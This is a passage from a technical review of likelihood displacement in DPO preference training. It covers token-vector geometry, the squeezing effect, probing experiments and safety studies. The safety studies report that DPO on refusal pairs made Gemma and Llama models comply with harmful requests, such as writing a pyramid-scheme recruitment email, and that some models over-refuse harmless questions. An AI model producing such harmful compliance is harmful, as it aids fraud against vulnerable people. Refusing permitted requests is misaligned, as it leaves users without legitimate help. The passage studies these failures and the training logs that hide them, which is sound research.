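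The same point weakens Yan and colleagues' comparison of DPO with separate reward models. They find that a reward model's gradients are balanced, but they measure these gradients with respect to the rewards. DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced in exactly the same way.

Part of the explanation still holds in terms of score vectors. Unlikely tokens generally have longer score vectors, so the probability of an unlikely rejected response can fall quickly, and its fall can have a large side effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* similarly describes already unlikely responses losing a disproportionate amount of probability. But pushing the rejected response down steeply does not by itself lower the preferred response's probability. Yan and colleagues' argument also relies on the two responses sharing tokens and patterns, and the gradient condition measures this overlap.

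### Pairs with close ratings

Recent work also links displacement to pairs in which annotators barely favoured one response. Papers often call these small-margin pairs, where the margin is the gap between the two responses' quality ratings, not their log-probabilities. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart.

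They divided UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels by this gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. The model trained on the widest gaps did best on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and results worsened as the gaps narrowed. With narrow gaps, the loss also fell more slowly, and the model separated preferred from rejected responses less well.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues cite likelihood displacement as a likely reason. Their training curves for the three samples plot the loss, the accuracy and the difference between implicit rewards, none of which shows whether the preferred responses lost probability. When two responses have close ratings, the higher-rated one is also more likely not to be the better one, and such errors would slow learning even without displacement.

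A small rating gap also doesn't imply a high CHES score. Two good answers can have the same rating but little text in common. Ratings can also differ widely when the text is nearly identical, as with a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit. Pairs with small gaps were still useful with another loss. The model improved when Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained it with DPO on the wide-gap pairs and then with SFT on the preferred responses from the small-gap pairs.

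## Where does the freed probability go?

When the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it. The DPO loss has no term for those others, but the gradient still determines which of them gain. Let $s_y$ be the score vector of some third response $y$. A small step on one pair changes its log-probability at a rate proportional to

$$s_y\cdot(s_w-s_l),$$

so $y$ gains if its score vector lines up better with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Multiplying this rate by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ gives the change in probability itself. To absorb much of the freed probability in one step, a response therefore needs a favourable alignment and a noticeable probability to begin with.

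Researchers have proposed two accounts of where the probability goes. The first explains the alignment by the vectors that represent individual tokens. The second, the squeezing effect, explains the outcome by how likely each output already is.

The freed probability can be tiny. When a long response's log-probability falls from −40 to −50, it frees about 4 parts in a billion billion. Users notice a change only when the probabilities of many similar texts change together, or when next-token probabilities shift enough to change what the model writes. A one-word response can start with a large probability and lose nearly all of it, which makes it much easier to track where the probability goes.

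### Alignment between token vectors

The final matrix of a language model has one row for each token, called the token's unembedding. The score of token $z$ is the inner product of its row $W_z$ with the hidden embedding $h$. When a pair consists of two single tokens, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, because the gap between the two scores grows fastest that way. Every other token's score changes too, by an amount that depends on how its row lines up with this direction. Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues expresses this for any token $z$ outside the pair:

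$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;\propto\;W_z\cdot(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})+c,$$

where $c$ is the same for all such tokens.

Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions and the pair prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is (−0.2, 0.5). A step of size 1 along it has these effects:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
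| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Never (rejected) | (1.2, −0.5) | −0.49 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Yes | (−1, 0.3) | +0.35 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 0.29, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most probability. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes".

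Theorem 1 describes when the preferred token's probability falls. Two quantities push it down. The first is the inner product of the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors, which is 1.2 here. The second is how closely all other tokens' vectors align with the difference between those two vectors, weighted by the other tokens' current probabilities. Because of this weighting, the result depends on the starting probabilities. If "Never" started at 0.30 and "Yes" at 0.10, "Yes" would still rise, to 0.17, but "No" would stay at 0.60.

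The example leaves out the update to the final matrix. That update raises the preferred token's score by $\|h\|^2$, lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount and doesn't change the others. On its own, it can only raise the preferred token's probability, as the earlier result for independent scores showed. With the probabilities in the table, including this update would make the probability of "No" initially rise instead of fall if $\|h\|^2$ were above about 0.27.

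With the same vectors, a pair that prefers "No" to "Yes" instead changes the scores by +2.00 for "No", +2.55 for "Never" and −2.09 for "Yes", so "Never", a near-synonym of "No", gains more than "No" itself. Pairs with clearly different meanings should therefore shift probability to words like the preferred one, while pairs with similar meanings can shift it almost anywhere.

Razin and colleagues split $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ in real models into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for every model and word pair they examined. Earlier research had found that directions in this space often correspond to meanings, so a step mostly perpendicular to the preferred token's vector can raise the probability of words with unrelated or opposite meanings. The theorem does not imply that it must, so one has to compute the alignment for each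 model and word pair.

### Which words gained in the single-prompt experiments

In the one-word experiments on Persona, a dataset of statements to agree or disagree with, Razin and colleagues recorded how far the preferred token's probability fell and which tokens gained probability. They ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt in each run, used ten prompts per word pair, and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. In the table, "spellings" covers differences in capitalisation and in whether the token begins with a space, since the model treats these as separate tokens.

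| Model | Pair | Largest fall of the preferred word | Gaining words with a similar meaning | Gaining words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of No | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of No | Yes, Yeah |
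| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The results fit the pattern the geometry suggests. When the two words were opposites, the probability went to another spelling of the preferred word, so even Llama's drop from 0.99 to 0.03 barely changed the answer. When the two words were close in meaning, words with a different or opposite meaning also gained probability.

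Opposite words often gained probability only briefly. In OLMo's eight stable runs with "No" preferred over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5 and was among the top three gainers in every run. By step 25 the largest gain was 0.90, for "no" with a leading space, and by step 100 two spellings of "no" had gained a combined 0.84. A model stopped after five steps would often have given the opposite answer, but one trained for all 100 would not. The effect was rarer in Gemma, where "Yeah" was among the top three gainers at step 5 in one run out of ten and "yes" in two, while "No" itself gained in all ten.

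Each fall in the table is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs, so a fall can appear even when the preferred word ends up more likely. In four of the six settings, the preferred word was more likely after 100 steps than at the start, by an average of 0.18 for OLMo's "Yes", 0.71 and 0.84 for Gemma's "Yes" and "No", and 0.86 for Llama's "Sure". Those runs contained a temporary dip before or after a rise, and do not meet the formal definition of likelihood displacement, which compares the end of training with the beginning. The exceptions are OLMo with "No" over "Never" and Llama with "Yes" over "No", where other spellings had largely replaced the preferred one.

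Probability also moved to words outside the preference pair in variants of the experiment. When OLMo was trained on "No" over "Never" with the IPO loss, "Yes" had gained 0.50 by step 25 in all ten runs, before "no" overtook it. Without earlier fine-tuning, Gemma trained on "Yes" over "No" sometimes moved towards "Something", which is neither a synonym nor an opposite. Llama trained on "Sure" over "Yes" moved to "certain" by step 25, with an average gain of 0.93, and then returned to "Sure".

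### From single words to long responses

For longer responses, the geometry gives a formula but few predictions. Theorem 7 in the same paper covers a response that begins with a different token from either member of the pair. Its log-probability depends, as before, on how its first token aligns with the difference between the pair's first tokens, and also on the inner products between its hidden embeddings and those of the pair. The coefficients of these products are mostly positive for the preferred response, but Razin and colleagues found their signs hard to determine for other responses.

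In the formula, a response that begins like the preferred one gets extra terms that generally raise its probability, while one that begins like the rejected response gets terms that lower it. Beyond that, the theorem can't be used to predict which kinds of long text will gain probability. The paper therefore examines refusals of unsafe requests, where responses are easy to sort into good and bad.

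Some of the probability can also move towards answers to other prompts. The spillover between one-token pairs, described earlier, usually favours the token preferred for the other prompt. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a similar effect during SFT with full responses. The preferred answer to one training question became more likely as an answer to a different question, even though the model never saw the two together. They suggest that this causes some hallucinations, where a model borrows facts or phrases from an unrelated answer.

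### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's account of DPO starts from the push against the rejected response and the way a softmax reacts to it. Consider one next-token prediction with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_V$ and scores $z_1,\dots,z_V$, and hold the hidden embedding fixed. The one-token score vector from the previous section has the entries $1-p_y$ for token $y$ and $-p_i$ for every other token $i$. A downward push of size $\eta$ on token $y$ moves the scores in the opposite direction:

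$$z_y\leftarrow z_y-\eta(1-p_y),\qquad z_i\leftarrow z_i+\eta\,p_i\quad(i\ne y).$$

All the other scores rise, each in proportion to the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.70 gets 70 times the boost of a token with 0.01. Because the softmax keeps the total probability at one, tokens with a small boost can end up with less probability than before.

With four tokens and a step of size 1, the outcome depends heavily on which token the push targets:

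| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down token 4 | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down token 1 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Pushing down the least likely token, token 4, raises the probability of the most likely token by 0.103. Only 0.008 of that comes from token 4, and the rest comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the push did not target. Pushing down the most likely token instead spreads its lost probability over the other three.

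For a small step, a token $i$ other than $y$ gains probability exactly when

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_y.$$

When the push targets token 4, the threshold is 0.528, and only token 1 is above it. When it targets token 1, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. The threshold is higher when the distribution has a sharp peak, which makes the sum of squares large, and when the target is unlikely, so that little is subtracted. Together, these conditions leave the most likely token as the only one that gains. Ren and Sutherland prove that the target always falls and that the most likely token other than the target always rises. Whether the remaining tokens rise or fall depends on the shape of the distribution.

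They illustrated this with a small 50-class classifier in which classes 5 to 11 were relatively likely. When they pushed down class 11, the most likely one, its probability moved to classes 6, 9 and 10. When they pushed down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 gained and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10.

When DPO uses off-policy data, the rejected responses are often already unlikely under the model being trained. Strongly pushing down the probability of such a response should then concentrate probability on whatever output was already most likely, which need not resemble the preferred response.

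### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation covers only the downward push, but a DPO step also pushes the preferred response up. When both pushes act on the same prediction, the terms that cause squeezing cancel. Suppose token 3 is preferred and token 4 is rejected. The combined step adds 1 to token 3's score, subtracts 1 from token 4's and leaves tokens 1 and 2 unchanged. The probabilities of the four tokens become 0.610, 0.174, 0.213 and 0.003. Token 1 now loses probability, and the preferred token gains more than all the others lose to squeezing in the first case.

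In longer responses, the text before each token differs between the preferred and rejected responses, so the two pushes mostly act on different predictions. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. They leave the interaction between the two pushes to future work, so their case for squeezing in real DPO rests mainly on experiments.

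### Tracking responses outside the training pairs

Ren and Sutherland built a probing set from 500 training prompts to see what happened to responses that do not appear in the loss. For each prompt they tracked the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, preferred responses to other prompts, unrelated English sentences and random strings of words. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset or UltraFeedback.

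During DPO, all of these responses lost probability, though in some runs the preferred one rose briefly first. The preferred response fell slowest, followed by its rephrasings, then the rephrasings of the rejected response, and finally the rejected response itself. This order fits the idea that changing one response's probability also affects similar text. It also counts against the most reassuring explanation of displacement, that probability merely moves to other wordings of the preferred answer, because ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred responses lost more probability than the originals. However, these rephrasings are only a few of the possible wordings, and they share ChatGPT's style.

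The log-probability of the model's most likely next token, which Ren and Sutherland summed over every position in the response, did rise, from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For a 100-token response, this means the typical probability of the top token increased from 0.32 to 0.53. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from −130 to −90.

The "greedy response" in this measurement consists of the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding tokens of the preferred response. The model never generated this sequence. In greedy generation, a model adds its most likely token to the text and continues from there. Here, if the model's top choice at position 5 differed from the preferred response, the context for position 6 still contained the preferred response's fifth token. The top tokens therefore need not form a coherent sentence, and the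 model might never reach most of those contexts on its own.

The measurement also selects the top token anew at each checkpoint, so the total rises whether the original favourite gains probability or a token that began in second place gains enough to overtake it. The rise from −113 to −63 therefore shows that predictions became much sharper along the preferred text. The squeezing account specifically claims that the gains went to the tokens that were most likely before training, which the rise does not establish because token geometry could produce the same curve.

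Two comparisons support the squeezing account more directly. When Ren and Sutherland ran SFT for longer before DPO, the probabilities of the tracked responses then fell faster, as expected if longer SFT sharpens the distribution and makes the rejected response less likely. When they ran SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses, which makes the rejected one likely before DPO begins, the greedy total dropped at the start of DPO instead of rising.

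### A theorem about whole responses

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, extend the claim from tokens to whole responses. According to their theorem, when a DPO step lowers the probability of the preferred response, the lost probability goes mainly to $y^*$, the model's most likely output outside the preference pair.

The proof starts from the fact that changes in probability sum to zero across all responses, so if the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, the remaining responses together gain what those two lose. Jian and colleagues then assume that every response other than the pair and $y^*$ has a probability close to zero and a score vector unlike those of the pair. Under these assumptions, $y^*$ must receive the gain.

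The argument depends mostly on this assumption. It can be reasonable for a short factual question, where a few answers account for nearly all the probability. For an answer of several hundred words, even the most likely text usually has a tiny probability, and almost all the probability lies in the responses left out of the proof. The assumption is justified partly by treating the preferred and rejected responses as the most probable outputs, but both are unlikely in the off-policy case, where squeezing should be strongest.

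In one experiment, researchers prompted a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters with "11 × 12 = ?" and sampled 500 answers. They used the five most likely correct answers as preferred responses and five incorrect answers as rejected responses, excluding the model's most likely output, $y^*$, from both groups. During DPO, the log-probability of the preferred answers and $y^*$ rose, while that of the rejected answers fell. DPO can therefore raise the probability of an output outside the training pairs. However, because the preferred answers also became more likely, the experiment does not test where probability goes when a preferred response loses it.

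### How much unrelated text loses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* adds a separate measure for unrelated responses and compares each with its value after SFT. For Pythia-410M trained with DPO on Anthropic's HH data, the average log-probabilities changed as follows:

| Responses | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −24.76 or −27.55 (the paper gives both) |
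| Most likely outputs | +5.85 |

Unrelated responses lost about as much as the rejected ones, although none of them appeared as a rejected response in the training pairs. This matches the broad fall that Ren and Sutherland described, and the top predictions sharpened in a similar way. When the paper's method weakened the push against rejected responses that were already unlikely, unrelated responses lost only 1.4 to 3.9 units. This is good evidence that pushing down already unlikely responses causes much of the fall in unrelated ones.

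These figures are logarithms, so their changes cannot be added to find how much probability moved. An unrelated sentence whose log-probability falls from −200 to −225 becomes tens of billions of times less likely, but frees almost no probability because it had almost none to begin with. A large drop for unrelated text shows that such text became even less likely under the model, but it is little evidence of where the probability that affects the model's actual output came from or went.

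### Separating the two pushes

Changes in log-probability combine the effects of the upward and downward pushes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate these effects using endpoint probing. They take the final model's answers to held-out prompts as endpoints, then test at earlier checkpoints whether each part of the update would have made those answers more likely.

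If $y$ is an endpoint, the preferred response contributes $s_y\cdot s_w$ and the rejected response contributes $-s_y\cdot s_l$, both weighted by the loss and averaged over the data. A positive contribution moves the model towards its eventual answers. The sum of the contributions closely matched the actual effect of a single step in both DPO and a reinforcement learning method.

Wang and colleagues first tested training that only lowers the probability of text. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to forget specified text. This training moved the models towards their final answers at every checkpoint. Lowering the probability of some text can therefore steer a model in a consistent direction by itself, as the squeezing account implies.

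The result was different for DPO, in an experiment that trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and used held-out prompts from the same dataset. The upward push on preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the downward push had no clear effect on that movement. The squeezing calculation for a single downward push was therefore a poor guide to what the trained model wrote for familiar kinds of prompt.

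For prompts from HH-RLHF, a different dataset about helpfulness, the upward push at first moved the model towards its final answers and the downward push moved it away. Later in training, the two pushes switched roles. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters showed a similar late change. Wang and colleagues call these prompts out-of-distribution because they come from another dataset, not because the answers were strange. They suggest that the late effect may help DPO generalise to new prompts.

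In endpoint probing, the endpoints are whatever the final model writes, good or bad, so a positive contribution doesn't indicate quality. The method also measures only the direction of each push, not how much probability moved.

### Familiar, opposite and unfamiliar text

The two accounts make different predictions about the kind of text that gains:

| Kind of text | Token geometry | Squeezing effect |
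|---|---|---|
| Familiar or similar to the preferred response | Gains when the pair differs clearly in meaning | Gains if it is already the model's most likely output |
| Opposite in meaning to the preferred response | Can gain when the pair is similar in meaning | Gains only if it is already among the most likely outputs |
| Unlike anything the model would normally write | Can gain if its tokens align with the difference | Loses probability |

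The two accounts are compatible because the rate given at the start of this section depends on both alignment and current probability. In the best-known example, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned the models before DPO to answer some Persona prompts with "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" and the others with "Yes", "Sure" and similar words. "Yes" may therefore have been fairly likely even where "No" was preferred, in which case either account could explain its gain. Their tables list how much each token gained but not how likely it was beforehand, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

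The accounts differ most on unfamiliar text. The DPO loss permits a policy that puts 90% of its probability on a response missing from the data, as in the three-response counterexample of Xu and colleagues. Squeezing makes that outcome improbable for a response that starts with near-zero probability, because pushing down another response lowers it further. Token geometry allows such a response to gain log-probability at every step. However, a gain of 5 in log-probability would raise a one-in-a-million response only to about one in 7,000, so the response would need a strong and lasting alignment to become noticeably likely.

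Likely tokens can also combine into unlikely text. A model that becomes too confident in its top choices may start repeating a phrase in which each word is the most probable continuation of the last. Ren and Sutherland link squeezing to this kind of degeneration and found repetitive responses from their DPO-trained models. Every word of such a response would count as familiar in a token-by-token analysis, even though the response as a whole is unlike anything a person would write.

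Neither account measures the quality of the text that gains probability. An increase in the most likely output would produce the same curve whether that output is correct or mistaken. The experiments also do not compare complete, freely generated responses from before and after training and sort them by meaning. The one-word experiments come closest, because a list of tokens covers every possible first word, but a longer answer that begins with "No" can still go on to agree.

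## Does the freed probability land on unsafe or untested behaviour?

Sometimes it does. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests, and both then complied with far more of them. Other models have improved at their tasks while their preferred responses lost probability, so a drop in that probability alone is not a sign of damage.

Behaviour is unsafe if it could do harm, for example by giving instructions for a crime, and untested if neither the preference pairs nor any evaluation covers it. The freed probability goes to responses outside the pair, which nobody compared with the preferred one. Cho and colleagues call these responses out-of-distribution. The term covers harmless rewordings of the preferred answer as well as nonsense and dangerous replies, so one has to read what the trained model writes to find out which it produces.

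### Training models to refuse

Razin and colleagues took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and used about 370 for training and 65 for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had some safety training, each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a separate reward model chose the preferred one.

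Because the models already refused most of the prompts, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Razin and colleagues then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, for one pass over the data:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in log-probability of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

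These refusal rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The IPO loss gave similar results.

One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original responses were short refusals that ended with the same offer of other help. After training on this pair and the others, the model wrote the email, presenting the scheme as an "exclusive healthcare community". The same catastrophic displacement occurred in the one-word experiments, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes".

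Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of non-refusals. In both cases, preferred responses lost probability and refusal rates dropped. The result for refusal pairs fits the idea that probability moves to the opposite of what the pair contains, but if that idea were right, training on non-refusal pairs should have raised refusal rates.

### Fixes that kept refusal rates up

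Razin and colleagues compared three changes to the training. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which people had labelled one response a refusal and the other a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, meaning those whose two responses the model represents least alike. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals.

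| Training | Gemma: change in preferred log-probability | Llama: change in preferred log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

With filtering, the preferred responses lost probability almost as fast as in the failed Gemma run, yet the models refused more often. The SFT term made preferred responses more likely but increased refusals less than filtering did, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned its weight for the highest refusal rate. The filtered run therefore meets the formal definition of displacement, but the displacement was benign with respect to refusals, presumably because probability moved from the refusals in the dataset to other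 refusals.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, which is less than one training batch of 32. On the paper's stated settings, the filtered run would therefore have a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. Less training could explain why refusals did not collapse, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and beyond that refusal rates dropped again. The gold run also used one fifth of the learning rate used in the other runs.

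### How far the result reaches

Both models are small by current standards, and the prompts come from a single benchmark. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which the loss still went down, which was 50 times the rate they used in their one-word and CHES experiments. A lower learning rate might have changed the refusal rate less.

The data also contained little information about refusing. Most pairs consisted of two refusals ranked by the reward model, so the models were mostly trained to prefer one refusal over another, and rarely to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. The outcome is more striking because the experiment used no helpfulness data, so nothing in the pairs rewarded the models for being more obliging. Normal preference training mixes safety prompts with many other kinds, and the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in such a mixture.

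The risky situation is common, however, because developers often run several rounds of preference training. From the second round onwards, the model generating the pairs has already learned to refuse, so two answers sampled for an unsafe prompt will mostly both be refusals. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement occurs everywhere, and they call for more work on where it does.

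### Safety tests from 2025 and 2026

The later studies described here use DPO on safety data, but with different models, prompts and preference pairs from the SORRY-Bench experiment, so none directly replicates it.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a one-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the reward margin reached 1.0 and the preference accuracy about 100%, but the model's freely generated answers did not change. In a run with near-perfect training metrics, the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. Since it did not tend to refuse before DPO, it could not have repeated the collapse in the SORRY-Bench experiment.

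*MCP Safety Training* (2025) studies attacks that use harmless-looking requests against models with access to external tools. Before training, no model in the study refused more than 25% of the attacks under the strictest count, though the average refusal rate was about four times the strict one. After DPO training on 4,410 preference pairs, refusals were still rare enough that the researchers added a second method.

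Refusals can also increase during the DPO stage of a large training pipeline. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how often OLMo-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, refused to answer sensitive questions about culture. The refusal rate rose from the base model to the SFT model and again to the DPO model, where it was 18.6%. These questions were not requests for harmful help, so the extra refusals are not clearly an improvement in safety.

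In the most systematic of these tests, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) made 3,145 pairs by inserting security flaws into working programs and preferring the version without the flaw. DPO raised the share of secure code for all six models, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, even though the two programs in a pair are often very similar, which might be expected to cause displacement. SFT on the secure versions raised the share by 12.8 to 16.6 points. Yin and colleagues did not track log-probabilities on this task, so it is unknown whether the secure programs lost probability.

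These results suggest that safety can collapse, but that this is far from inevitable. The SORRY-Bench models had a strong tendency to refuse and were trained mostly on pairs of refusals, and none of the later tests is known to combine those two conditions.

### Why training logs do not show where probability went

The loss, the margin and the preference accuracy depend only on the two responses in each pair. The preferred response's log-probability shows whether displacement has occurred, but it covers only that response. None of these metrics shows how probability is spread over other responses.

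Suppose a model answers an unsafe prompt with one particular refusal 30% of the time, a second refusal 25% of the time, other refusals 25% of the time, and compliance 20% of the time. DPO then trains it to prefer the first refusal to the second. Two outcomes are possible:

| | First refusal (preferred) | Second refusal (rejected) | Other refusals | Compliance | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
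| Before training | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Outcome A | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Outcome B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 33% |

With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 in both outcomes, the accuracy is 100%, and the implicit reward of the preferred response is −0.09. A developer who watched only these numbers could not tell a safer model from one that complies two-thirds of the time.

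The training logs can also look excellent when behaviour has hardly changed, as with the Brazilian model. The training software computes the margin by feeding the model a stored response and recording the probability of each token, whereas a model writing freely has to produce the first words of a refusal itself. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward margin of 1.0 means that the preferred response became about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. Even if all of this came from the refusal becoming more likely, a refusal that started at a probability of one in a billion would reach only about one in 45,000. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* therefore recommends checking every run against text that the model generates itself.

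The same problem affects general quality. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work by Zhang and Ranganath showing that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate against other models.

### Measurements that do show it

The most direct check is to sample answers to the same prompts before and after training and sort them by type, as Razin and colleagues did when they measured refusal rates. Some of the prompts should be ones not used in training, and the categories should match the risk. Measuring refusal rates would reveal the change from outcome A to outcome B above, but not whether a model had started to give false medical advice.

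Sampling can easily miss rare behaviour. If 300 sampled answers contain no harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. An alternative is to compute the probabilities of a fixed list of responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines a model's refusal probability as the total probability it gives to a predefined set of refusals. The paper studies the opposite problem, models that refuse harmless requests. During the early and middle phases of safety training, the refusal probability for normal prompts rose to about 10%. Such a rise can reveal a growing tendency to refuse before any refusal appears in the model's output.

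The same measurement on unsafe prompts could give early warning that refusals are weakening. After displacement, though, the list's total probability can fall even if the model refuses as often as before, because probability may have moved from listed refusals to wordings that aren't on the list. The list therefore needs many wordings, ideally including some from the trained model.

A third option is to track the log-probabilities of several types of held-out response. Yin and colleagues did this for code. They tracked the preferred and rejected programs, similar programs and, for a task about speed, programs that were faster or slower than the preferred one. Under DPO, every type lost probability, with the rejected programs and their near-copies losing most, while the model's top predictions gained. So none of the tracked types was the main destination of the freed probability. Identifying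 the actual destination would have required reading and testing what the models wrote.

### When the fall is harmless or useful

DPO became popular because it works well for general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign there. An open-ended question has many good answers, so users won't notice if the preferred response loses probability to others of the same quality. DPO's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because some prominent models, including Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron, used an SFT term to keep the probability of preferred responses from falling. But loss functions that reduce displacement do not always produce better models. SquaredPO, for example, clearly reduced displacement and was more robust to long training, yet *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* describes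 its results on standard benchmarks only as competitive with those of DPO.

A fall in the probability of preferred responses can also be useful when better answers exist than those in the data. Tajwar and colleagues built an artificial task in which shorter answers earned a higher reward and the starting model rarely wrote short ones. Training with DPO produced much shorter answers than training with SFT on the preferred responses. SFT can only imitate the better answer in each pair, whereas a contrastive loss can move the model further in the direction that separates better answers from worse ones. The two methods did equally well when the starting model already produced the best answers often.

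Tajwar and colleagues found similar results on real preference data from AlpacaFarm, where DPO improved the average reward more than SFT on the preferred responses did, even though the preferred responses became less likely. They interpret the movement of probability to responses outside the data as extrapolation and warn that it can produce good or bad responses.

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model is better when its preferred responses are more likely. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each objective. Throughout training they measured the average log-probability of preferred responses on held-out pairs. They also had the models answer 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to estimate how likely each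 answer was to beat one from a competing model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The best models assigned moderate likelihood to preferred responses. A curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with about a quarter less error for both model sizes. The largest margins did not give the best results. With DPO and IPO, very large margins coincided with falling win probabilities after about 1,000 steps.

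Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a moderate fall in likelihood to diversity. Models with lower likelihoods used a wider range of phrases across their answers, which seems to have helped on unfamiliar prompts. Models with higher likelihoods did better on two tests of factual recall, where there is usually one right answer and variety helps little. These are correlations across runs with different settings, so likelihood may not be the cause, and the win probabilities depend on one reward model's scores.

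They also propose two signs that the fall has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. Early in DPO and IPO training, the probabilities of these tokens become more even, because the words of the preferred response become less probable relative to reasonable alternatives. Later, a few other tokens begin to dominate, and this reversal often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, performance fell instead because the ten tokens together lost probability to the thousands of less likely ones, and outputs became more random. A developer could use either sign to decide when to stop training, but neither measures whether the text that gains probability is safe.

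### Reasoning and code with a right answer

In mathematics and programming, probability lost by a correct solution is more likely to move to a wrong one, because most possible solutions are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* makes this argument and cites several papers, including the one by Pang and colleagues, for the claim that DPO tends to degrade mathematical and reasoning performance.

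The paper by Pang and colleagues is weaker evidence than this suggests, because their model's accuracy rose despite the displacement. At most, displacement may have made the improvement smaller. The larger Mixtral model from the NCA experiments is a clearer case of harm, because its reasoning scores fell under DPO.

Yin and colleagues tested the argument by comparing programming tasks with and without a verifiable best solution. They expected DPO after SFT to add little or do harm when the goal was correctness, because a program that passes all the tests cannot be improved on. They expected it to help when the goal was speed, because a faster program than the recorded one may well exist.

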